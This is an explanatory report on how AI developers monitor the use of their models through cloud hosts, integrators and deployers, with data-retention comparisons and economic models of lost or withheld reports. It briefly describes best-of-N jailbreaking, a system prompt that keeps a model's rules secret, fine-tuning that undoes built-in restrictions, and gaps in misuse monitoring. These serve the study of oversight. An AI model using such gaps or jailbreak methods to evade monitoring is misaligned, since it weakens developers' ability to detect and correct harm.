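# How AI developers oversee the deployers of their models when several companies stand in between

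## Who stands between an AI developer and the people its model reaches?

AI models like the one behind ChatGPT are expensive to train, and far more companies use them than train them. Some sell access to a model, some build products on it, and others buy those products for their own staff or customers. For the developer, oversight means finding out how these companies use its model and being able to step in when that use does harm. A developer that serves users directly can check its own records, but when other companies stand in between, it depends on their records and their willingness to share them.

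An earlier form of this worry is the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that AI services make this worse because the contributors are now separate organisations, each of which keeps control of its own component and rents it to the next. Their early examples include exam-proctoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition for universities, and copywriting software that repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3.

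In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a language model, and a cloud host offers it to business customers. A software firm buys access from the host and builds a recruitment assistant that scores CVs against the job description and recommends whom to interview. An employer buys the assistant, and its recruiters follow the scores. The assistant then starts to reject applicants who meet every requirement of the job. The cause could be a new version of the model, a setting at the host, the software firm's instructions to the model or the way the employer described the vacancy. The applicants get a rejection without an explanation, and neither they nor the developer know that the other exists.

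### The roles, and what EU law calls them

The *developer* trains the model. A *cloud host* runs another company's model on its own servers and sells access to it, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service. An *integrator* builds a product on the model and sells it to others. The *deployer* uses that product in its own work or offers it to the public. The *end user* is the person who uses the system directly. An *affected person* is someone the system produces a result about, who often never uses it. Any organisation between the developer and the end user is an *intermediary*. Together, these organisations form a *delegation chain*, in which each passes on use of the model under terms set by the one before it. *Upstream* means towards the developer and *downstream* means towards the end user.

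The EU's AI Act sorts the same parties under different names:

| Role | In the recruitment case | Term in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Cloud host | The company that sells access to it | No term of its own |
| Integrator | The software firm | Provider of an AI system, or downstream provider |
| Deployer | The employer | Deployer |
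| End user | A recruiter at the employer | "User", which the Act does not define |
| Affected person | A job applicant | "Affected person", with no role as an operator |

The term "provider" is confusing because it covers companies at different points in the chain. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under its own name. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many systems. The developer is therefore the provider of a model, and the software firm is the provider of a system. A "downstream provider" is a system provider that integrates a model, whether its own or somebody else's, so a developer with its own chatbot is also a downstream provider.

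The cloud host doesn't fit neatly into the Act's categories. The definition of "distributor" covers firms that make an AI *system* available, so a host that sells only access to a model seems to fall outside it. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, treats the host as an intermediary supplier of inputs. RTR's *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, notes that users and affected persons, the last two rows of the table, are not actors within the meaning of the Act. The Act lists actors in order to assign duties, and it assigns none to these people.

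A company's role can also change. An employer that puts its own brand on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the duties of a provider, as RTR explains. So does an employer that repurposes a lower-risk system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applications. The threshold for models is different. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only in some cases under the Commission's July 2025 guidance.

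### Four chains

The employer could get its CVs sorted in at least four ways, each with one more company in the chain than the last.

1. Developer → employer. A recruiter pastes CVs into the developer's own chatbot.
2. Developer → software firm → employer. The software firm builds the assistant on the developer's own programming interface (API), the channel through which one program sends requests to another.
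3. Developer → cloud host → software firm → employer. The product is the same, but the software firm buys the model from a host.
4. Developer → cloud host → maker of a general assistant → software firm → employer. The software firm builds on another company's AI product, which in turn contains the model.

Even in the first chain, a recruiter who screens applicants with a general chatbot has probably changed the chatbot's intended purpose. On Schnurr's reading, that change makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The company behind the chatbot must then cooperate with the employer and give it the information it needs, unless the company had clearly ruled out such a change of use.

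Schnurr's scenario A corresponds to the fourth chain without the host. A general-purpose system adds functions, a user interface and safety measures to a model, and another company builds a high-risk product on top of that system. Sometimes one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with GPT and ChatGPT. When different companies make them, as with OpenAI's GPT and Microsoft's Copilot, the system's maker may lack full information about the model. Anything the software firm learns about the model from that supplier is then second-hand.

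His scenario B extends the third chain. The software firm has a contract with the cloud host but perhaps none with the developer. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, possibly from another supplier. It may also attach a retrieval system that looks up documents and feeds them to the model with each request. These documents can change every day, even if the firm fine-tunes the model only once.

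Suppose the software firm fine-tuned the model on past hiring decisions and let it look up job descriptions that the employer rewrites every week. Either the fine-tuning or the job descriptions could cause the wrongful rejections, so the developer could test its original model thoroughly and still not find the problem.

Scenario B also shows that "chain" is a simplification, since data suppliers join from the side. Some companies also fill several roles. Microsoft, for example, hosts other companies' models and sells Copilot. AI agents can also form chains while they run, with no person choosing the next link.

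### What passes down, and what comes back

Oversight along a chain needs two flows. In one, terms and safeguards pass down from the developer. The developer forbids certain uses in its contract with the host, and a *flow-down clause* requires the host to impose the same ban on its own customers, who must do the same with theirs. The developer also passes down warnings about the model's limits, instructions for its use, and the refusals and filters it has built in.

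Information passes up the chain towards the developer through logs, complaints and reports. A *log* is an automatic record of what a system received and did. An *upstream report* is information that a deployer or intermediary sends back towards the developer, voluntarily or because the law requires it, such as an incident report or a usage summary. Someone has to write a report, whereas a log is made even if nobody has noticed a problem. But a log stays with whoever runs the component. The makers of high-risk systems must keep the logs that are under their control, Schnurr notes, yet a firm that reaches a model through an API typically cannot see the logs on the model's side, and a cloud customer may get partial access or none. In the recruitment case, the host might hold a record of each request, the software firm a record of each score, and the employer the list of people it turned away.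 It could take all three records to establish that the assistant rejected a qualified applicant, and why.

There is some dispute about how information should reach the software firm. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to settle in a written agreement what information and help the suppliers will give. Read literally, this suggests that every supplier, including the developer, should deal directly with the software firm. Schnurr prefers a sequential arrangement, in which the software firm deals only with its direct suppliers and each of them collects what it needs from its own suppliers. His main argument, which is hard to answer, is that a firm cannot sign an agreement with a company it cannot identify, or with one that does not know its product is in use.

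The price is that everything then rests on the contracts further up, about which, as he concedes, Article 25(4) says next to nothing. He would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, which in the third and fourth chains leaves the developer with no duty of its own towards the software firm. (CERRE's members, Microsoft among them, supported the project or gave input. CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the contents.)

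### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a chain beyond which an organisation can no longer see who is involved. A company normally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with, but past that it is mostly guessing. In the recruitment case, the developer knows the host and might know of the software firm. The employer knows the software firm and might know which host it uses. Together they know every company in the chain, but they have no contract with each other and no particular reason to talk.

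The developer may be unable to see the names of companies further down the chain or the instructions they give its model. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that a company places before whatever the user types, and several companies in a chain can each add one. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation can see only its own contribution, although the combination shapes what the model produces. The software firm might tell the model to favour unbroken employment, and the employer might add, through a settings page, that only ten people may reach the shortlist. Neither instruction looks alarming alone, but together they could lead the model to reject a well-qualified parent who took two years off, and the developer would have seen neither.

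Requiring everyone to disclose what they know would partly help. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the organisation that uses the system: companies keep it to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality; the company that created the risk doesn't know it did so; or the risk arises from the interaction of several companies' components and appears only in use. A duty to disclose addresses the first reason but does little about the other two, because nobody yet has the knowledge to pass on. In those cases, the developer needs to hear from the people who use the product.

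### What is known of real chains

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map the network of organisations in the AI supply chain from public documents. For each of 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, they ran Google searches month by month from November 2022, combining the company's name with words such as "partnership", "licensing" and "acquisition". A language model processed every page twice and extracted pairs of organisations, recording which one supplies, funds, owns or regulates the other. The resulting network draws on more than 13,000 documents up to October 2026 and contains about 9,700 organisations. Stricter filtering, which among other things drops organisations that appear fewer than three times, leaves 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

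Some of the links are real examples of the chains above. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, appears as a user of OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, which is the first half of the third chain. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, so those clients are two steps from OpenAI. Counting supplies of every kind, Cen and colleagues find 852 organisations within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 924 within two steps downstream of Anthropic.

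These counts need care because a path on the map does not prove that a model was passed along it. Microsoft, for example, sells its customers many products unrelated to OpenAI. Entries can also be out of date. One describes Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology as exclusive, but an April 2026 article in the same dataset reports that the exclusivity has ended.

The entries seem reliable. When the researchers checked 50 random relationships by hand, they confirmed 45 in full, could not check the sources for four, and found one with the wrong status. But this check could not detect missing links, which are the bigger problem. The searches ran in English with San Francisco as their location, paywalls blocked some pages, and coverage is densest around the 36 companies that the search started from. Most importantly, the sources are news articles, press releases and company blogs, so the data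 leaves out deals that both sides keep private. About 80% of the links, counted month by month, rest on a single document, so very probably many others have no public document and are missing from the data.

In the recruitment case, the software firm might well announce its deal with the cloud host, because a famous supplier impresses customers. The employer has no such reason to announce that it bought software to sort CVs. Public information therefore becomes scarcer closer to the deployers, and a developer that wants to know who they are would have to ask the companies in between.

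## What can the developer see of its model's use?

A developer may want to know who the customer is, what passes through its model, what product the model is part of, and what happened to people afterwards. In the recruitment case, a developer that runs its own model can record the CVs and scores, because they pass through the machine it runs on. It also knows the name of any company that holds an account with it. The product and what happened to the applicants are harder for it to see, because requests to the model don't have to include that information.

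The developer may not be able to see even the CVs and scores, depending on which company runs the model and what that company's contract lets it keep.

### The developer's own interface

If the software firm calls OpenAI's API directly, OpenAI logs that use by default. As of November 2026, these *abuse monitoring logs* can contain prompts, responses and the results of *classifiers*, programs that sort content by type of harm. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

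In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deleted API prompts and outputs within 30 days by default, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* The November text of its *API and data retention* describes a stricter default, under which the company does not retain conversation content except for its most capable models. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep the content for up to two years. The June page also allowed it to keep the scores from those systems for up to seven years.

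The exception covers Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors, as listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic requires data from these models to be retained for at least 30 days on every platform, arguing that some misuse can't be detected from a single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Any one of them might look like an isolated question, so a company that deletes each request after answering it can't tell that they form a series.

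By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Most traffic is therefore checked only by software. Even on this route, unauthorised resellers can hide the final users from the developer, as Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* reports.

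### Agreements to keep nothing

Many business customers don't want the developer to hold their data. Under *zero data retention*, the developer stores no prompts or outputs after returning the answer. OpenAI grants this only to customers it has approved. Its looser option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but lets the customer use features that store data for other purposes. With either option, OpenAI makes customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. In the recruitment case, the software firm would have to ensure that the employer's recruiters follow them.

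Under such an agreement, the developer's automated checks can still examine each request as it passes through. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, whatever the customer's settings. Anthropic may still keep flagged conversations for up to two years. The main thing the developer gives up is the ability to compare requests over time.

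In August and September 2026, both companies announced ways to regain some of that ability. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. OpenAI says its staff have no access to the retained content.

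Anthropic's version sends alerts to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse. The customer's own staff handle any alerts. Anthropic designed this with more than 100 customers, many of which have rules about who may see privileged or confidential material. Such rules would give a bank reason to prefer this design.

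Alerting the customer should work well when it is the victim, for instance of stolen credentials, but less well when it is misusing the model itself, because the alert then goes to the organisation that Anthropic would have reason to suspect. Anthropic has other ways to catch such a customer. Eligible companies may use the Fable models with zero retention until the new system is ready, and Anthropic says that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all their traffic. But real-time classifiers are likely to miss a pattern that shows only across weeks of requests.

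OpenAI has reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a dishonest customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

Anthropic also allows the makers of some products built on Claude to offer zero retention to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. So the employer in the recruitment case could go through the software firm to get an exemption from monitoring, without a contract with the developer.

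### Through a cloud host

When a customer buys a model through a cloud host, either the host or the developer may handle the customer's data, including prompts. Anthropic is the *data processor*, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Amazon is the processor for Claude on its Bedrock service. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, with Anthropic as the processor for one and Google for the other.

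Bedrock's rules for Claude changed sharply in 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had long kept developers out of the accounts in which it ran their models, as its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explained. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* let AWS share only its classifiers' metrics with developers, not prompts or outputs.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted the model on Bedrock had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, to be kept for 30 days and subject to human review. The June text of AWS's *Data retention* confirms the sharing requirement. In principle, a developer could now see everything that a host's customers sent to one of its best models.

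That arrangement has since changed. By July, Anthropic's guidance placed the retained data inside AWS, and in the November text of AWS's *Data retention*, a new setting has replaced the old one. AWS now keeps the content for up to 30 days, and its staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires for access. The old setting still exists, but it no longer causes AWS to share anything with a developer. AWS gives no reason for the change.

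What AWS keeps depends on the model. For Fable 5 and 5.1, according to the November text of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all traffic for automated analysis, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. That presumably covers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, which AWS began to sell on 8 September (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, AWS keeps nothing. Whether anyone upstream of the software firm holds a record of the applicants' scores therefore depends on which model the firm chooses.

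It is unclear what the developer still learns about misuse on Bedrock, because the November text no longer mentions sharing classifier metrics. AWS handles enforcement by writing to the customer when it suspects a violation, and it may suspend access. The developer may still learn some customers' names, because AWS consults it before granting zero retention on a model that normally requires storage. Customers who qualify for Anthropic's new safeguards get zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock until the end of 2026.

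In Microsoft Foundry, what a developer can see depends on whose model the customer picks. For OpenAI's models, automated systems and Microsoft staff analyse prompts and outputs for harmful content and patterns of misuse, and OpenAI has no access to the prompts or outputs. Microsoft lets some customers apply to modify this monitoring, although it warned in 2025 guidance that detection may be less accurate without human review. For Claude, Anthropic is the data processor, so an employer that switches from GPT to Claude within Foundry would have its prompts handled by Anthropic instead of Microsoft.

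### Isolated networks and downloaded weights

Some customers run a model on a network with no outside connection, such as one that holds classified military material. US defence agencies got access to Claude on classified networks through the software firm Palantir. The customer then holds every log and decides whether anyone screens it and what to pass on. Secrecy rules may stop it from sharing prompts. Anthropic's new safeguards also leave the logs with the customer, but let Anthropic's detection systems examine them. On an isolated network, the customer would have to install such systems before they could examine the logs, and someone would still have to carry any alert out to the developer.

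The developer sees least when it publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run the model. Whoever downloads them can run the model without an account, and the developer receives nothing unless the user sends it. Schnurr notes that a customer that has fine-tuned a model may also move its version to another host or onto its own servers. A host that screens OpenAI's other models may not screen the open-weight ones. AWS exempts four of OpenAI's open-weight models from its retention rule, probably because a determined abuser could run them elsewhere.

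The table is current as of November 2026, except the entry for OpenAI's models in Foundry, which draws partly on earlier guidance from Microsoft. The last two rows follow from how the routes work.

| Access route | Who holds prompts and outputs | Who screens for misuse | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI | Content and classifier results |
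| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic: nothing by default, 30 days for Covered Models, up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic | Content in passing, plus whatever it keeps |
| Own API with zero retention | Nobody at the developer, apart from flagged exceptions | Automated checks on each request; at OpenAI, the customer must also police its users | Content in passing, but no history to compare |
| Claude in Foundry, on Claude Platform on AWS, or on Google Cloud (Anthropic-managed) | Anthropic, as data processor | Anthropic | Much the same as on its own API |
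| Claude on Google Cloud (Google-managed) | Google's cloud, 30 days for Covered Models | Automated systems | No stored content |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS, including its staff | No content |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | AWS, automatically | No content |
| OpenAI's models in Foundry | Microsoft, unless it has agreed to modify monitoring | Microsoft, including its staff | No content |
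| Isolated network | The customer | The customer, if anyone | What the customer chooses or is allowed to pass on |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | Nothing automatically |

### Instructions that others in the chain cannot see

*Position is Power* describes a hierarchy in which the instructions in the developer's system prompt outrank those in the deployer's, which outrank the user's. For the study, Neumann and three colleagues could write the deployer's system prompt through each model's API, but they could not access the developer's.

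The developer can't rely on asking the model what instructions it was given. Microsoft has suggested that its customers use a system prompt telling the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". If a model does describe its instructions, no outsider can check whether the description is accurate.

Neumann and her colleagues tested whether the placement of information matters in six commercial models. They used 50 demographic descriptors, on subjects such as religion, disability and union membership, and put the descriptor in the system prompt, in the user's message or in neither. In one experiment they measured the sentiment of the models' descriptions of different groups, and in another they compared how the models ranked groups in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. All six models gave more biased descriptions when the information was in the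 system prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. In the ranking task, system prompts could also move the results further from the baseline than user messages did.

Current models may behave differently from the ones in the study, but the result is a reason to take hidden instructions seriously. The software firm could change the output by moving a line about the assistant's users from one field to another, and a recruiter would have no way of noticing.

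The company that runs the model is best placed to see all the instructions, because they must reach the model to have any effect. That company is the developer when customers use its own API, and AWS when they use Bedrock. But the combined text may not show who wrote what. If the maker of a general assistant and the software firm each contribute a paragraph, the developer may receive them as one block under a single account. The developer could then read the instruction to favour unbroken employment without knowing which company to contact.

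### One request, several logs

Modern products also let the model use tools, such as a web search or a company database, and each tool can leave a record somewhere else. When a customer uses Anthropic's tool for operating a computer, the screenshots and files stay in the customer's environment. When a model on OpenAI's API sends data to an outside tool server, that server's retention policy applies to the data. If the recruitment assistant looks up an applicant in a separate personnel system, the supplier of that system may hold the only record of what the system returned.

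Even a single company's records can be in several places. AWS applies its retention setting separately in each region, and when it processes a request in another region, it stores any retained content there. One conversation can also fall under two sets of rules. In an example AWS gave in June, Fable 5's safety classifier declines a request and the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8's rules applied to the answer, so AWS did not share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's records could have contained the declined request but not the reply, and any stored copy of the reply would have been at AWS.

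The companies also delete their records at different times. Suppose an applicant challenges her rejection after two months. The developer or host will probably have deleted the prompts, unless a classifier flagged them. The software firm might still have her score, and the employer its shortlist, but neither record contains the full text the model received. Some developers let customers attach identifiers for their own users, but these don't help if the other companies use different identifiers or none. Then someone would have to match the remaining records by time and content, and every company that holds them would have to cooperate.

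### What a complete log would leave out

If the developer instead kept every prompt and output indefinitely and had the staff to read them, it would see the CVs, the job descriptions, the instructions and the scores. It could work out that the product was for hiring, and perhaps guess the employer from the vacancies.

The developer still would not know what the product did with the scores. If the software firm's code discards everyone who scores below 70, that cutoff doesn't have to appear in any request to the model. The traffic would also be the same whether a recruiter checked every low score by hand or never looked at one. To tell a wrongly low score from a deserved one, the developer would need to know whether the applicant could do the job, and even the employer rarely finds that out about people it turned away.

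Misuse screening doesn't target this sort of harm either. The signals Anthropic lists for its new safeguards include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. A recruiter's request to rank ten candidates contains nothing for a classifier of forbidden requests to flag, even if the model then marks down parents who took time off.

In *Safe beyond sale*, an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) similarly distinguish between information about who uses a model, how they use it, and what harm results. They point out that companies can disclose some of this from existing records, while the rest requires an assessment. They found that most companies had the records but not the assessments. Retaining more data would give a developer more records, but it would not show how the rejected applicants fared.

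The public sees less of a model's use than its developer does. According to Stein and Dunlop, outsiders in 2024 could learn which businesses used which models only from broad surveys and online activity, partly because hosts worried about competition and privacy. They also noted that developers were less open about what happened after release than about the models themselves and how they had made them, and that the available measures covered only part of what happened after release.

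## Why do longer chains lose information and control?

A developer that wants to know how the rejected applicants fared has to find out from the employer, and in a long chain that information passes through several companies. Each of them can leave it out, shorten it or get it wrong. The same can happen to the developer's instructions on their way down the chain. Counting these losses is the simplest way to see why length matters.

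### A small loss at every link

If each link in a chain loses a share ε of the instructions it receives, the chain has lost 1 − (1 − ε)^k of the original instructions after k links. With ε = 0.03, the loss is 14.1% after five links and 26.3% after ten. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give these figures for AI agents that hand tasks to one another, and mention narrowing each agent's authority as a remedy. They describe the formula as a conceptual model, and they assumed the 3% rather than measuring it. Over the four links of the longest recruitment chain, the developer would lose 11.5% of its instructions at 3% per link, but 59% at 20% per link.

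The idea goes back to Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), on what limits the size of firms. Williamson defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. A firm with n levels has n − 1 handovers, so if α is the same at each, the total loss is 1 − α^(n−1), which is the same formula with α in place of 1 − ε. The fraction can also differ between handovers. In an example from *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), 90% of the top manager's instructions reach the boss intact and 95% of those reach the worker, which leaves 85.5%.

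Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a line. In one experiment, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl gradually became a recognisable cat. Bartlett also noticed that people were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. A company that garbles a report may therefore sincerely believe that it has forwarded it. For example, the employer might write that the assistant rejected two qualified applicants, both with career breaks. The software firm could shorten this to "a scoring problem with some CVs", leaving out the career breaks, which were the useful part, and the cloud host could then pass it on as a complaint about quality.

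Williamson counted losses both up and down the hierarchy, since a top manager needs accurate data from below as well as obedience. He added that a manager with no spare time can take on more subordinates only by learning less about each. He argued that control weakens even if everyone shares the same goals, and weakens further if they don't. A developer with thousands of deployers has the same problem. It could deal with all of them directly and know little about each, or rely on summaries from intermediaries and miss what they leave out.

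Marris and Mueller disputed in 1980 that the losses must compound, arguing that effective monitoring could keep errors in check. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn recount this argument but reject it because monitoring can't make a copy more faithful than the original. That seems right, but it matters less when the recipient can consult the original. A developer can publish its usage policy so that the employer can read it without relying on the host's version. But when a report is passed up the chain to the developer, the original information is in the employer's applicant files, which the developer can't open. Repeated copying is therefore a bigger problem for reports than for instructions.

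A developer can also build a restriction into the model itself, so that it doesn't depend on anyone passing it on. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that another company can undo such a restriction by fine-tuning the model, although doing so limits how well that company can meet its own aims. They also trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on photographs of birds, with fairness requirements of varying strength on the original models. The stricter the original requirement, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned versions, so the developer's choice still affected later models, but not simply as intended.

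### Which faults the developer hears about

The same arithmetic applies to reports travelling upwards. In the fourth recruitment chain, the employer, the software firm, the maker of the general assistant and the cloud host must each forward a report before the developer sees it. If each forwards 80% of the reports it has, about 41% reach the developer (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

A report is more likely to get through when several deployers meet the same fault. If five employers report it and their reports travel separately, the chance that all five get lost is 0.59^5, or about 7%, so the chance that at least one arrives is about 93%. The table gives the results for chains of different lengths, and its last column doesn't assume that the reports travel separately.

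| Links from employer to developer | A single report arrives | At least one of five arrives, with separate decisions | At least one of five arrives, if each intermediary forwards all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 64% | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 97% | 64% |
| 4 | 41% | 93% | 51% |

With separate decisions, the chain's length matters a great deal for a fault that only one deployer notices and hardly at all for one that many notice. In the four-link chain, the developer never hears of 59% of these isolated faults. Some of them will come from unusual combinations of different companies' settings, and the developer is also unlikely to find those faults by testing its own model.

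In the four-link chain, there is also a 25% chance that exactly one of the five reports reaches the developer, who would then know about the fault but have no way to tell that it was widespread.

These figures assume that every link loses the same share of reports and that the losses are independent, but neither assumption is likely to hold. If three companies forward 95% of reports and the fourth forwards 20%, only 17% arrive. Using the chain's average forwarding rate of 76% in the formula would give 34%. One company that rarely forwards reports can therefore block most of what the others pass on, and a longer chain is more likely to include such a company.

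The five reports are not independent if the employers all use the same product. They then all go to one software firm, which may have a policy on complaints of that kind. If it decides that wrongly low scores are the employer's problem, it will forward none of the five. The last column of the table shows the results if every intermediary makes such an all-or-nothing decision, with an 80% chance of forwarding. In a four-link chain, the chance that the developer receives any report falls from 93% to 51%. It would stay at 51% with a hundred employers, because an intermediary that blocks one report would block them all.

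Companies along the chain may also drop the same reports. Suppose 80% of reports describe something alarming, and every company forwards those and drops the rest. Then 80% arrive however long the chain is. But the missing reports all describe less alarming problems, probably ones like a competent applicant getting a slightly low score. A developer that looked only at how many reports arrived would think the system worked well.

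Finally, the calculation assumes that a report has already been written. If an employer notices a wrongful rejection only one time in ten, the developer has a 4% chance of hearing about it through four links, or 19% with five employers and separate decisions. The formula also leaves out delay, which can make a report arrive too late to be useful.

### Intermediaries with something to lose

Companies can lose information by accident or through their own routines, but they may also have reasons to withhold it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studies a principal who hires an agent to do some work and a supervisor to observe it. In his example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the owner, who otherwise sees only that the pieces arrive.

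If the owner can see every contract, her problem is easy to solve. She pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying in the report. She can then make the worker's pay depend on the number of faults.

This fails when the supervisor and the agent can make a deal that the owner doesn't see. Tirole considers a contractor who supervises a subcontractor and signs with him only after signing with the owner. The owner can pay the contractor less when he reports many faults, and hope that he passes the penalty on to the subcontractor. But the two do better if the contractor reports few faults and they share the extra money. In this extreme case the owner learns nothing, whatever she pays, and has no reason to hire a supervisor.

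Tirole expects most such favours to be non-monetary, and he argues that long relationships make the deals easier to enforce. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that these deals distort information. Crozier found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers.

An AI chain looks similar in some ways. The developer sets its terms before the software firm signs up a particular employer, and doesn't see their contract. But Tirole's owner pays the contractor, whereas in an AI chain the employer pays the software firm, which pays the companies above it. The software firm therefore has a motive to stay silent even without a secret deal, because it loses a customer if its report gets the employer suspended. The developer loses revenue too, so it may be less eager for bad news than Tirole's owner.

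The motive would be weaker if the owner could observe something that depends on quality, because she could then tie the contractor's pay to it. The result is so extreme because she sees only the delivery. A developer that runs its own API can check a software firm's reports against the traffic it sees, but a developer gets no content to check them against when its model runs on Amazon's Bedrock. Tirole also finds no loss if the outcome is purely financial and the supervisor bears all of it and doesn't mind the risk. A software firm that had to compensate every wrongly rejected applicant would be closer to that position than one that only loses customers by speaking up.

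An intermediary can also avoid learning what a deployer does. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts payment to stop monitoring, and so has nothing to misreport. A software firm that sells an employer an exemption from data storage may have good reasons, such as protecting applicants' privacy, but it too will have little to report later.

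### Messages through interested parties

Tirole's supervisor can hide what he knows in return for a favour. Even without a favour, an intermediary might slant a message to get the developer to act in a certain way. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models a message that must pass through a chain of such intermediaries to reach its final receiver. "Cheap talk" is communication that costs nothing and that the receiver can't verify. Everyone in the chain knows that the others have their own interests and interprets their messages accordingly.

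If nobody chooses messages at random, intermediaries cannot improve the information that gets through, and their order makes no difference. In a supplementary appendix from 2011, Ambrus and colleagues also show that making any one intermediary more biased can only shrink the set of possible outcomes. A software firm that always wants fewer complaints to reach the developer therefore does the same damage whether it sits next to the employer or next to the host. In this model, the firm can do this without suppressing anything, because the developer knows the firm's interest and discounts what it says, including truthful reassurances.

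Ambrus and colleagues point out that none of this holds when the parties randomise, and that an intermediary can then improve communication. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes one way this can happen. A junior official reports to a minister through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior garbles the junior's messages in a particular way, which weakens the junior's incentive to distort them.

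In the recruitment case, an employer that wants a refund has a reason to exaggerate the assistant's faults, since exaggerating helps its case if the developer reacts to every detail. A software firm that wants to protect its product might make the details vaguer before passing them on. A small exaggeration then makes less difference, so the employer has less reason to exaggerate. The developer receives a vaguer version of a more honest complaint, and may be better informed overall.

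It would be unwise to design a reporting system around this effect, because it requires the right kind of blurring and two biases that offset each other. Two companies that both profit from the employer's continued use of the product are biased in the same direction, so their biases don't offset. Ambrus and colleagues also give a condition under which every outcome matches one that could occur without randomisation, so the intermediary's advantage disappears.

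In other models, adding an intermediary doesn't always have the same effect. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) studies a sender who tries to persuade a receiver through a sequence of mediators with no information of their own. One mediator never benefits the sender, but a second can improve the sender's result. The sender's gain shouldn't reassure a developer, because the sender of an upstream report is the deployer, which may want to look compliant.

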